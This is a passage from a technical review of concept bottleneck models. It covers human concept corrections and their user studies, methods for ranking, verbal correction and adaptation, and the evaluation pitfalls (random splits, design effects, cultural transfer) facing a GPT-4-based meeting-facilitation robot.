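The test in *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) gives the classifier the answer more directly. Their model describes a picture in several captions, removes any class names, and has a text classifier decide from the captions alone. For a test they call "human intervention", they took the 20 classes misclassified most often in each of three datasets, added the true class's most important phrase to every caption, and ran the classifier again. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 points, for example from 41.7% to 55.5% on birds. No human took part, and the phrase came from the true class rather than the picture. The test shows that the classifier responds to the phrase, but a user would have to know the true class to choose that phrase, and so would not need the classifier.

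Human labels can cause a milder version of the problem. Koh and colleagues used majority voting to give all photographs of a bird species the same 112 "correct" values. A simulated correction with these labels can mark a red breast as present even when the bird was photographed from behind. After enough corrections, the scores identify the species, and accuracy rises more than it would if people corrected only what they saw.

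### What happened when people made the corrections

Furby and colleagues ran two studies in which people chose which concepts to change. In the first, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with experience in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images. Each image showed either a malignant melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless growth). A CBM with 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", gave a second opinion, which was right for seven of the ten images. Participants could move a slider for each concept and see the model's answer change.

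In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of blackjack each, 14 of them with advice from a CBM. Its concepts included the sum of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. Half of the players had an accurate model, which chose the move recommended by a published strategy guide 98.9% of the time. The others had a model that did so 81.3% of the time, because Furby and colleagues had trained it on a deck whose aces and sevens looked different. Within each half, one group saw only the suggested move, a second also saw the concepts, a third could also correct them, and a fourth had saliency maps as well, which are heat maps showing the parts of the image that affected a concept score.

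Many participants never touched the sliders. Seven of the 12 doctors made 93 corrections, and 23 of the 52 players who had sliders made 243. The reported averages imply that these corrections occurred in only 32 of the 120 diagnoses and about 60 of the moves.

| | Skin images | Blackjack, accurate model | Blackjack, inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 93 | 84 | 159 |
| Corrections that changed the model's answer | 14 | 13 | 16 |
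| Single edits to near 0 or 1 | 48 | 11 | 72 |
| Other edits | 45 | 73 | 87 |
| Effect on the model's accuracy | mostly lower | lower | higher or unchanged |

Only about one correction in eight changed the model's answer. Furby and colleagues interpret the single edits to near 0 or 1 as attempts to fix a mistake, and the others mostly as experiments to see how the model reacts. This helps explain why corrections made the accurate blackjack model worse. It had almost no errors to fix, and nearly nine in ten of the edits to it were experiments, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that attempts to fix mistakes do harm.

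The skin study's result is harder to explain away, because the diagnoses didn't improve even though the corrections made the concept scores more accurate or left them about as accurate as before. With one to three corrections, the model stayed close to its original accuracy, and with more it did worse. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weighs the concepts differently from the doctors, so correcting a concept that a doctor thinks worth fixing may have little effect on the diagnosis or shift it in the wrong direction. Leakage could also be a cause, because overwriting a score deletes any extra information it carried. With only 32 corrected cases, chance could explain much of the result too.

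The final diagnoses didn't improve significantly either. Doctors who made corrections were right 78.6% of the time and those who made none were right 78.0% of the time, with a p-value of 0.46. For blackjack, the results by group are as follows:

| Group | Made corrections | Could correct but didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 83.8% | 86.6% |
| Accurate model, saliency maps | 83.4% | 83.4% |
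| Inaccurate model | 84.3% | 75.7% |
| Inaccurate model, saliency maps | 86.6% | 83.5% |

The pattern makes sense, because correction can help only if the model makes mistakes. Over all four groups, however, the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.195). The players also chose for themselves whether to use the sliders, and those who did may have been more attentive or better at the game. (The paper's table puts the overall accuracy of players who made corrections at 83.3%, below that of the others at 84.7%. The two labels are probably swapped, since none of the four groups that made corrections scored below 83.4%.)

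Seeing the concepts without being able to edit them seems to have helped more. Players who saw the concepts without sliders chose the right move 91.0% of the time with the accurate model and 81.4% with the inaccurate one, compared with 84.6% and 78.1% for players who saw only the suggested move. The difference was significant at p = 0.042, but this is weak evidence because each group had 13 people and Furby and colleagues ran several such tests.

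### Do corrections lead people to trust a model too much?

Furby and colleagues used agreement with the model as a measure of trust, and their two studies gave different results. When the doctors made no corrections, they agreed with the model in 81.8% of cases, although it was right on only 70% of the images. When they did make corrections, they agreed with its original answer in 65.6% of cases. Furby and colleagues suggest that using the sliders helped the doctors judge how far to trust the model. But the doctors may just have used the sliders when they already doubted the answer.

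The blackjack players agreed with the model more often when they made corrections (86.7%) than when they didn't (77.1%). This counts agreement with any answer the model gave during a move, so each edit gave the model another chance to match the player. Even so, agreement with the model's last answer was 83.3%, up from 76.7% with its first. Some players may have adjusted the concepts until the model supported the move they preferred, which would raise their confidence without improving the move. Furby and colleagues warn that non-experts may follow the model when they are unsure.

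The players did notice real mistakes. As they gained experience, they made fewer edits to correctly scored concepts but still made about two corrections per move when the model had scored concepts incorrectly. However, they could see the cards, while a leader who disagrees with a 2 for "Passive" has no comparable way to check the score.

Earlier work on related systems is also mixed. Furby and colleagues describe a system that recommends text documents based on a profile of concepts. Users' edits improved accuracy by 20% to 47% over the initial profile. In another study, people labelling images with a model's help were right 72.7% of the time if they could choose which parts of the image it focused on, compared with 73.6% for people who couldn't. One likely reason for the difference is that users know best what they want to read, so their corrections gave the recommender information it couldn't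 get elsewhere. A meeting leader can also add such information when she knows something that isn't in the transcript, for example if a quiet participant told her beforehand that he had a sore throat.

### Which concepts should a leader check?

A leader has less time than the doctors or the card players had. The robot scores a new segment every minute, and she has to follow the conversation while she reads. If she sees that advice is wrong, she can ignore it more quickly than she can find the score behind it. Correcting a score is worth the effort mainly when she is unsure what to do, or when the robot is silent and she suspects it has missed something.

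Correcting concepts in real time is more feasible when the list is short. Furby and colleagues cite research in which people preferred to see no more than 32 concepts. The concepts shown must also be the ones that determine the decision, as they usually are in MM-CBM, which adds up only the five largest contributions. With only the top three contributors, ImageNet accuracy was 79.2%, compared with 81.7% for the full model. Removing those three cut accuracy to 12.9%, while removing three random contributors cut it to 47.8%.

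The robot could also show only the concepts whose correction would change its advice. Finding them takes one multiplication per concept if the decision layer is linear. The next table uses the weights that Zhao and colleagues report, with invented scores and scales. In this example, the robot recommends stepping in, with a logit of 0.60 and a probability of 65%.

| Concept | Weight | Score | Largest change towards "no" | New probability |
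|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal Barrier Discussion Scale | 0.446 | 2 out of 5 | 2 to 0 | 43% |
| Privacy Issue | 0.644 | yes | yes to no | 49% |
| Admiration | −0.524 | no | no to yes | 52% |
| Sad | 0.463 | no | none | 65% |

Only the first two concepts could reverse the advice on their own, so the leader could leave the others alone. The robot should also consider how likely each score is to be wrong. A developer could estimate this by having GPT-4 score the same minute several times. The developer could then put a concept at the top of the list if its scores vary and correcting it would matter.

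Ranking is harder when there are many possible answers. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called FIGS-BD for this case. It turns each concept score into a yes or no and trains a set of small decision trees to reproduce the outputs of the CBM's decision layer, which is distillation in the strict sense.

Each image follows one path through each tree. The path tests at most three concepts and adds an amount to the score of every class. FIGS-BD has the user first check the path whose contributions differ most between classes. Suppose "long legs" and "grey body" together add 2.0 to "heron" and 0.1 to every other bird, while "has feathers" adds 0.5 to all of them. The user would check the legs and body first, because only a mistake there could change the answer.

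Shen and colleagues tested FIGS-BD on CUB and on TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which the backgrounds change between training and testing. In simulations, correcting the concepts that FIGS-BD recommended raised the accuracy of an ordinary linear CBM much more than correcting those chosen by a ranking based on the linear weights. When the trees also replaced the linear layer, accuracy without corrections fell by 3.9 points on both datasets, from 79.8% to 75.9% on CUB and from 51.8% to 47.9% on TravelingBirds. The trees did better than the linear model once three groups of concepts had been checked on CUB, or one on TravelingBirds. On TravelingBirds, the trees matched the linear model's 30-group accuracy after only seven groups.

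Seven groups can still contain up to 21 concepts, which is too many for a minute of conversation. The bird corrections were also simulated from labels. For news articles and restaurant reviews, which have no concept labels, three PhD students labelled the concepts in a small set of misclassified texts. FIGS-BD needed the fewest rounds of correction to reach the right answer, while the ranking based on linear weights did worse than a random order. In one review, a diner praised everything except the loud music. The model predicted five stars instead of four because it gave too much weight to "Customer Expectations", which the diner never mentioned. Only FIGS-BD led to a correction that fixed the rating. Because the test used only misclassified texts, it couldn't count correct decisions that corrections made wrong, and neither could the meeting robot's test.

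### Correcting a model in words

Another limitation of sliders is that users can change only the concepts already on the list. *Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the decision layer with a language model that reads the names of the detected concepts. An ordinary CBM first proposes the most likely classes. The language model then chooses one of them using the concepts, some worked examples and, optionally, a description of each class. The language model's weights stay unchanged.

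In one example, the model mistakes a crested auklet, a small seabird, for a rhinoceros auklet. Any of three messages from the user leads it to the right answer. The user can correct concepts by writing that the eye is white and the bill is orange-red. She can add a concept that isn't on the list, a feather that arches forward over the head. Or she can tell the model to compare the whole set of concepts with the examples instead of relying on one or two concepts.

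Chat-CBM was also more accurate before any correction. On birds, accuracy rose from 75.2% with an ordinary CBM to 81.5%, and on animals from 92.3% to 96.4%. On white blood cells, it fell slightly, from 98.8% to 98.6%. The blood cells show why correction sometimes fails in ordinary CBMs. The ordinary model was highly accurate there, but correcting its concepts didn't help, which He and colleagues attribute to leakage. Chat-CBM did improve with corrections, because its language model sees only which concepts are present, not their exact scores. (The candidate classes still come from a decision layer that uses those scores, so some leaked information can affect which answers are available.)

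For datasets without concept labels, He and colleagues simulated the user with a second language model, which was given the true class and decided which concepts to emphasise, remove or add. Within five such edits, Chat-CBM did better than ordinary CBMs trained on all the available data. As in the other simulations, the helper knew the answer, so the result shows that the model can be steered, but not that an unsure person could steer it to the right class. Because the corrections in these tests were either true or aimed at the true class, the tests also don't show how easily a mistaken user could make the model change a right answer to a wrong one.

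Words would suit a meeting better than sliders in some ways. A leader could type "he isn't passive, he's waiting for his turn", which explains the situation better than changing a 5 to a 0. But typing takes time, and participants might hear her if she spoke. The decision would also no longer come from a formula she can check, and the analysis that Chat-CBM writes with each answer may not describe how the model reached that answer.

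### One-off edits and changes to the model

Correcting a concept changes only one decision. If GPT-4 mistakes brief introductions for passivity in one meeting, it will probably do so in the next, and the leader will have to correct it again.

Even within a meeting, a correction may not reach everything that depends on the score. Zhao and colleagues fed the corrected scores only into the logistic regression, but the robot's running summary of the meeting also uses each segment's concept scores. In a live system, a false 5 for "Passive" could stay in the summary and affect the wording of later advice unless the robot also updated the summary.

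A lasting fix has to change the model, and the right change depends on what caused the error. If GPT-4 misapplies a concept, the developer can improve the concept's definition in the prompt. If the score is right but the decision is wrong, the concept's weight may be the problem. For example, correcting individual scores can't fix the negative weight of "Passive".

Changing a weight affects every segment where that concept has a nonzero score. If the developer changed the weight of "Passive" from −0.2 to 0.2, the logit would rise by 2.0 in every minute with a score of 5 and by 0.4 in every minute with a score of 1. That might correct the prediction for the silent participant but cause false alarms elsewhere. When concepts overlap, their weights also depend on one another, so refitting them all is usually safer than changing one by hand.

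Shi and colleagues give a small example of such a change. MM-CBM sometimes mistook a barber chair for a barbershop because it associated "a customer" more strongly with the shop. They made the association equally strong for both classes. This edit affects how the model scores every picture against those two classes. Among 100 pictures, it corrected five decisions and introduced two errors.

Leaders' corrections can help a developer decide what to change. If leaders keep lowering the "Passive" score during introductions, the definition probably needs an exception for people who are waiting to be asked. A new definition changes the scores of the old segments, so the developer would have to rescore all 517 and refit the weights before using it in a meeting.

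## Does a distilled model work for new groups and new users?

In their abstract, Zhao and colleagues claim that the meeting robot's CBM "generalizes across different groups" and that it passes on senior facilitators' expertise to improve novices' performance. But they report no results for separate groups and no experiment with novices, so neither claim has been tested directly. Studies of other models show that accuracy often falls when the people or surroundings differ from those in the training data, and a concept layer doesn't prevent this.

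### Three claims that need different evidence

A facilitator could take "it transfers" to mean that the CBM predicts an expert's markings for groups it has never seen, that it still does so when the person leading the meeting is much less experienced than the leaders in the training recordings, or that its advice helps a novice lead better meetings.

Testing the CBM on unseen groups requires recordings not used in training. Testing it with inexperienced leaders requires recordings of them, because some concepts probably depend on what the leader does. If a novice never asks the group to refine its goals, "Goal Refine Count" may stay at zero for reasons that have little to do with the participants. To show that the robot helps novices, a study would have to compare meetings they lead with and without it.

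Zhao and colleagues write in their discussion that the robot can offer prompts a novice "might not have considered". They refer to the comparison with GPT-4 and to selected examples of its advice, but no novice took part in either. They also leave other cultures, other languages and in-person meetings for future work, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's broad claim.

### Why random splits inflate accuracy

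The 517 segments come from eight recordings, or about 65 per meeting. Zhao and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation but don't mention keeping each meeting in a single fold. If they assigned segments at random, each test fold held about 13 segments from each meeting, and the model had trained on the other 52 or so, which had the same people, topic and leader.

Such a model can gain accuracy from patterns that hold only in one meeting. Suppose a participant's husband keeps walking through the room in a meeting where the expert marked nearly every minute for intervention. The model learns that "Privacy Issue" predicts a facilitator intervention, which holds for the rest of that meeting but might not hold in another group.

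*How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, a 2026 study of drone identification from radio signals, describes the problem with probabilities. A model should learn P(y | x), the probability of label y given input x. If the input also reveals which recording g it came from, the model can learn P(y | g) instead. This inflates benchmark scores most when the real task is hard and the recording is easy to recognise.

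Every recording in the drone data has a single label, so a model that recognises the recording can predict its label. A meeting contains both labels, so recognising it helps less, but still helps. Suppose the expert marked 90% of the segments in one meeting and 45% in another of equal length. A model that only recognised the meetings could answer "yes" for every segment in the first and "no" for every segment in the second, and it would be right 72.5% of the time.

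The concept layer may limit this effect, because a list of social scores reveals less about the speakers than their voices or faces would. But any inflation still favours the CBM over zero-shot GPT-4, which learned nothing from the other segments of each meeting. The CBM's reported advantage could therefore shrink on new groups even if GPT-4's accuracy stayed the same.

Two examples from outside social research show how much random splits can inflate accuracy. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) uses 600 segments resembling brain recordings, 20 from each of 30 people. Accuracy was 97% with random folds and 26 points lower when each test used a person absent from training. In *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026), a model sorted 684 sound recordings into three classes. Its accuracy fell from 96.8% with random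 splits to 35.4%, barely better than guessing, when the combination of microphone position and background noise was new.

These figures can't predict the loss for meetings. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) covers a closer case, in which different teams handle care episodes. It explains that ignoring which team handled each episode makes error estimates too optimistic if the model will be used with new teams.

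### How much evidence do eight meetings provide?

Similar segments also make an accuracy estimate less certain than their number suggests. Statisticians measure this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of segments per meeting and ρ is the correlation between two segments of the same meeting. For an accuracy estimate, ρ measures how much the model's errors cluster in particular meetings. Dividing the total number of segments by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of unrelated segments that would give the same precision.

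Zhao and colleagues don't report ρ, so the values below are assumptions. The margins are for 85% accuracy and a 95% confidence level.

| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Effective sample | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 517 | ±3.1 points |
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 124 | ±6.3 points |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 70 | ±8.4 points |
| 0.3 | 20.1 | 26 | ±13.8 points |

Even a modest correlation of ρ = 0.1 between segments from the same meeting reduces the effective sample to about 70 independent segments. Taking more segments from the same eight meetings would hardly help, because the effective sample can never exceed 8/ρ, which is 80 here. Adding eight meetings of the same length would double the effective sample to about 140.

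There may be even fewer separate groups, because the programme had three sessions and some of the eight recordings could show the same group at different stages. Some facilitators may also have led more than one of the meetings.

### Testing on whole meetings

Leave-one-group-out testing removes the overlap between training and test groups. The developer trains on all groups but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this until each group has been the test set. *Too Good To Be True* (2023), a paper on recognising human activities, describes the version that leaves out one person at a time. It also describes a more general method, group k-fold, which keeps all data with the same group label, such as a person or a date, in one fold.

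For the meeting robot, all recordings of a group should go into the same fold. A separate test should hold out all of one facilitator's meetings, to see whether the CBM has learned that person's style. The developer must also choose the strength of the elastic-net penalty using only the training groups, because choosing it on the test group would leak information about that group into the model.

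GPT-4 has already scored the segments, so this test would require only a few new logistic regression fits. The results for each group would matter as much as the average. A CBM that is 90% accurate in seven meetings and 40% accurate in the eighth averages about 84%, which would hide the poor result for the eighth group.

A small test group may contain too few examples of one class. *EduGage* (2026), a benchmark with data on the engagement of 16 people learning from videos, held out four people at a time for this reason. Some participants never gave ratings across the full range, so testing on one person at a time would have left some tests with almost no examples of one class. A meeting in which the expert marked almost every minute would cause the same problem, because it would have too few unmarked minutes to measure false alarms. The developer could hold out two groups at once or pool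 the predictions across groups before calculating the false-alarm rate.

Even if the eight recordings came from eight unrelated groups and the CBM worked well in all of them, it could still fail in as many as 31% of groups, at the 95% confidence level. This calculation assumes that the eight groups are a random sample of those the robot will be used with, which is optimistic if they all joined the same programme.

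### When the surroundings change

A CBM can fail on new data because its concept scores become wrong, its old weights no longer suit the concepts, or its list lacks a concept that now matters. *CONDA* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2025) repairs each problem separately, using unlabelled new images.

The method first makes provisional labels. For each new image, it takes the more confident of two predictions, one from the zero-shot foundation model and one from a linear classifier trained on the original data. It then makes three changes:

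1. It adjusts the concept vectors so that each class's concept scores resemble those in the original data.
2. It adjusts the decision layer to match the provisional labels.
3. It adds a few new concepts, with weights of their own, to capture what the original list missed.

The next table shows results for CBMs with a general-purpose concept list. Accuracy is averaged over classes, in percent. The foundation models are versions of CLIP, including a medical one for the tissue images.

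| Change in the images | CBM, original data | CBM, new data | CBM after CONDA | Zero-shot, new data | Linear classifier, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: noise, blur and similar damage | 92.6 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 66.7 | 84.1 |
| CIFAR-100: the same | 66.0 | 51.5 | 53.9 | 51.9 | 55.3 |
| Waterbirds: different backgrounds | 97.8 | 32.0 | 60.7 | 61.1 | 54.1 |
| Metashift: different surroundings | 97.9 | 84.5 | 93.7 | 94.7 | 80.4 |
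| Camelyon17: tissue images from other hospitals | 89.1 | 89.7 | 91.2 | 84.6 | 93.7 |

Waterbirds has only two classes, waterbird and landbird. An accuracy of 32% is worse than random guessing, so the CBM must have relied heavily on the background. Its almost perfect accuracy on the original data did not reveal this problem.

When noise or lighting changed, adjusting the concept vectors brought most of the benefit. That step had little effect when the backgrounds changed, but adjusting the decision layer and adding concepts helped a lot. Choi and colleagues found that three of the five concepts added on Waterbirds described feathers, wings and beaks, which the original list lacked.

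But CONDA can't reliably make a CBM more accurate than the models that supply the provisional labels. On Waterbirds and Metashift, it brought the CBM close to zero-shot accuracy. With another kind of CBM, which learns its concepts from data, CONDA lowered accuracy from 89.8% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 95.0% to 92.5% on the tissue images. In both cases the CBM had already been more accurate than the two models that supplied the labels.

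This would be a serious drawback for the meeting robot. The obvious source of provisional labels for new meetings is GPT-4's direct answers, which Zhao and colleagues report are worse than the CBM's. CONDA's first step also assumes that the classes stay about equally common, but one group may need far more help than another.

A model can become more accurate without relying on more relevant concepts. After adaptation on Waterbirds, land-related concepts began to count in favour of "waterbird". Choi and colleagues see this as a sensible adjustment to the new images, but an ornithologist would see one shortcut replaced by another. The model could fail again if the backgrounds changed.

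### Letting people remove bad concepts

People can instead tell the model which concepts it shouldn't use. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) presents a method for this called CBDebug. A user marks concepts such as "beach" or "forest" as irrelevant to recognising birds, and CBDebug removes them and retrains the model.

Removing concepts isn't enough, since other concepts may carry the same information. CBDebug uses the removed concepts' old scores to find the training images that reinforce the shortcut, and gives these less weight. It compares the real data with a copy with shuffled class labels, which breaks the link between bird and background. A classifier estimates the probability η that an example comes from the shuffled copy, and the example's weight is η / (1 − η).

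Suppose 100 training photographs show 50 waterbirds, 45 of them on water, and 50 landbirds, 45 of them on land. Shuffling would put about 25 waterbirds on each background. For a waterbird on land, η is 25 / (25 + 5), or 0.83, and the weight is 5. For a waterbird on water, η is 25 / (25 + 45), or 0.36, and the weight is 0.56. The five waterbirds on land now count as much as the 45 on water, and the background no longer helps to predict the class.

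CBDebug also blends images of the unwanted concepts into some of the typical photographs, for example bamboo into a picture of a waterbird on a lake. Six people tested the whole procedure on PIP-Net, which uses image patches as concepts, and on the post-hoc CBM, which uses phrases that CLIP scores. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the group where each model does worst, such as waterbirds on land.

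| Model and dataset | Original | Concepts removed | Removed, ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 79.4 |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 57.3 |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 51.9 |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 89.3 |

Removing concepts made the post-hoc CBM worse. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that this was because its list of only 10 to 30 concepts left it few others to use. Ordinary retraining let the model relearn the shortcut through related concepts. In their example, it gave a high weight to "water" after "beach", "sea" and "lake" were removed.

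The gains vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 16 points over the six sessions for the post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds. On the same task, reweighting without the blended images did slightly better than the full method, at 55.6%. When a language model chose the concepts to remove, worst-group accuracy on celebrity faces rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. A developer may have to accept more errors overall to improve accuracy for the group the original model served worst.

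A facilitation expert could use the same procedure on the meeting robot. If she thought "Privacy Issue" only marked the start of a session, she could remove that concept and give more weight to minutes that break the pattern. But the eight meetings may contain only a few such minutes, and weighting them very heavily would make the result depend on chance. She could also make the model worse by removing a concept that matters.

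### Do corrections still work on unfamiliar inputs?

*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) tested concept corrections on images unlike those in the training data, such as photographs with random black and white pixels. Correcting every concept made an ordinary CBM as accurate on the damaged images as on clean ones, because the decision layer then receives the same values whatever the image looks like.

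Concept embedding models didn't recover in this way. Their list of numbers for each concept carries extra information about the image, some of which remains after a person corrects the concept. On familiar images, this information makes up for missing concepts. With only a quarter of the bird concepts available, a concept embedding model reached 74.4% accuracy, compared with 56.5% for an ordinary CBM. On damaged images, it causes errors in the decision layer even after a person has corrected every concept, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call leakage poisoning.

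Their model, MixCEM, reduces the extra information when it is unsure about a concept. It multiplies that information by 1 − H(p), where p is the predicted probability of the concept and H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that runs from 0 to 1 for a yes-or-no question. The factor is 0.71 at a probability of 0.95, 0.12 at 0.7, and 0 at 0.5, where the extra information disappears. On damaged animal photographs with few concepts available, MixCEM's accuracy after corrections was up to about 48 points higher than that of the earlier concept embedding model.

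Damaged images still reduce MixCEM's accuracy. With 5% of the pixels corrupted and no corrections, it recognised only 29.7% of the birds in the version with few concepts, compared with 24.1% for the earlier model. Corrections also require a person who can still recognise the concepts in the damaged image.

The meeting robot's decision layer receives only a single score for each concept, so once a score is corrected, nothing from the original score can affect the decision. If a leader corrected every score for a segment of an unfamiliar kind of meeting, the regression would treat it exactly like a familiar segment with the same scores. This is useful only if the regression's weights are right for the new kind of meeting.

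### Are the scores or the weights at fault?

Human ratings can separate the two causes. The developer would record new groups and have the same expert mark when a facilitator should intervene. Other people would rate every concept without seeing GPT-4's scores or the expert's markings. The developer could then run the old weights on both GPT-4's scores and the human scores. After that, the developer could fit new weights to the human scores and test them on new groups left out of the fitting.

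The original meetings also need to be tested with human ratings in place of GPT-4's scores. The weights were fitted to those scores, including any systematic mistakes, so the replacement may lower accuracy even where nothing else has changed. The table shows invented accuracies for three possible causes of the same failure.

| Data and weights | Wrong scores | Wrong weights | Missing concept |
|---|---|---|---|
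| Original groups, GPT-4's scores, old weights | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Original groups, human scores, old weights | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| New groups, GPT-4's scores, old weights | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| New groups, human scores, old weights | 81% | 66% | 66% |
| New groups, human scores, new weights | 82% | 81% | 67% |

If the concept scores are wrong, the concept definitions need improving. Wrong weights need to be refitted using labels from the new groups. If refitting the weights on human concept scores doesn't help, the concept list probably lacks something that matters in those groups, or the expert's markings in those meetings are too inconsistent for a model to learn.

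A smaller repair is enough when the change is in how often a group needs help. The CBM may still rank the minutes correctly but predict "yes" too often. Precision would then fall, while the AUC, which depends only on the ranking, would stay about the same. The developer could adjust the regression's constant term without changing the concept weights.

### Other languages and cultures

Concept scores may be the weak point when a robot moves to another culture. A long pause can signal boredom in one setting and respect in another. In *Generalizable Engagement Estimation in Conversation via Domain Prompting and Parallel Attention*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2025) say that engagement models trained in one culture fail in another partly because nods and pauses differ in meaning.

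Their system, DAPA, competed in MultiMediate, a series of challenges in which models estimate how engaged a person is at each moment of a recorded conversation. *MultiMediate'24* (2024) added conversations in new languages and four-person discussions to the original test of two-person conversations. The 2026 winner was SEST, which Yu, Ghazali and colleagues (2026) describe in *Semantic-Enhanced Sparse Temporal Modeling for Dynamic Engagement Estimation in Multimodal Interactions*.

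The scores below are concordance correlation coefficients on validation data. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with human ratings. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the coefficient falls when a model's estimates are consistently too high or too low. A model that followed every rise and fall exactly but rated everyone one standard deviation too high would score 0.67.

| Conversations | DAPA | SEST |
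|---|---|---|
| Pairs speaking English, French or German | 0.851 | 0.864 |
| Pairs speaking Japanese or Mandarin | 0.717 | 0.738 |
| Four people around a table, speaking German | 0.655 | 0.687 |

Both systems did worse on the East Asian conversations, and worse still on the German group discussions, even though their training data included two-person conversations in German. Moving from two people to four may therefore be at least as hard as moving to another language, although the recordings also differ in seating and equipment.

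DAPA receives a learned list of numbers that identifies which dataset a conversation comes from. In a test of DAPA's components, adding this list to a basic version raised the score on the East Asian conversations from 0.669 to 0.705, but on the European ones only from 0.822 to 0.837. This fits the idea that the same behaviour needs to be interpreted differently in different places. But the method has to learn a list for each dataset during training, so it has no list for a culture that wasn't in the training data.

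DAPA learns from sound and video. SEST also uses the text of the dialogue. Google's Gemini Embedding 2 turns the text, sound and video into embeddings, but a network trained on human engagement ratings makes the final estimate. The results are therefore weak evidence of how GPT-4, without such training, would score a translated or foreign-language transcript. A direct test would have local raters score the same concepts in each language and check whether they agree with GPT-4 as much as they agree with one another. If Japanese raters agreed that a quiet participant was attentive while GPT-4 called him "Passive", the scores would be wrong. If the raters accepted the score but saw no reason to step in, the weights would need to change.

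### A trial with novice facilitators

To find out whether the robot helps novices, a researcher would have to randomly assign them to lead meetings with or without it. A third group should receive advice from GPT-4 without a concept layer, on the same screen and about equally often. Otherwise, any benefit might come from just having an adviser, and the trial couldn't show that the CBM contributed.

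The study should measure more than agreement with the robot. Experts who don't know which novices had help could judge from transcripts whether each novice stepped in at the right moments and how often she interrupted a conversation that was going well. Participants could report whether they felt supported, and the researcher could check some weeks later whether they had followed through on their goals.

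The novices should also lead a later meeting without any advice. Zhao and colleagues hope that novices will "borrow" an expert's intuition and learn faster, but a novice who does well only while the robot is running hasn't learned that intuition. One who has come to wait for the robot's prompts may do worse than before.

Members of one group influence each other, so the design effect matters here too. If each novice leads one group of six and the correlation between members' outcomes is 0.1, the design effect is 1.5. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two conditions with 80% power would take about 63 people per condition if their outcomes were independent. The design effect raises this to about 94 people, or 16 groups. Detecting a smaller benefit of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 44 groups per condition. A study with three conditions would therefore need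 about 48 novices to detect the larger difference and 132 to detect the smaller one.
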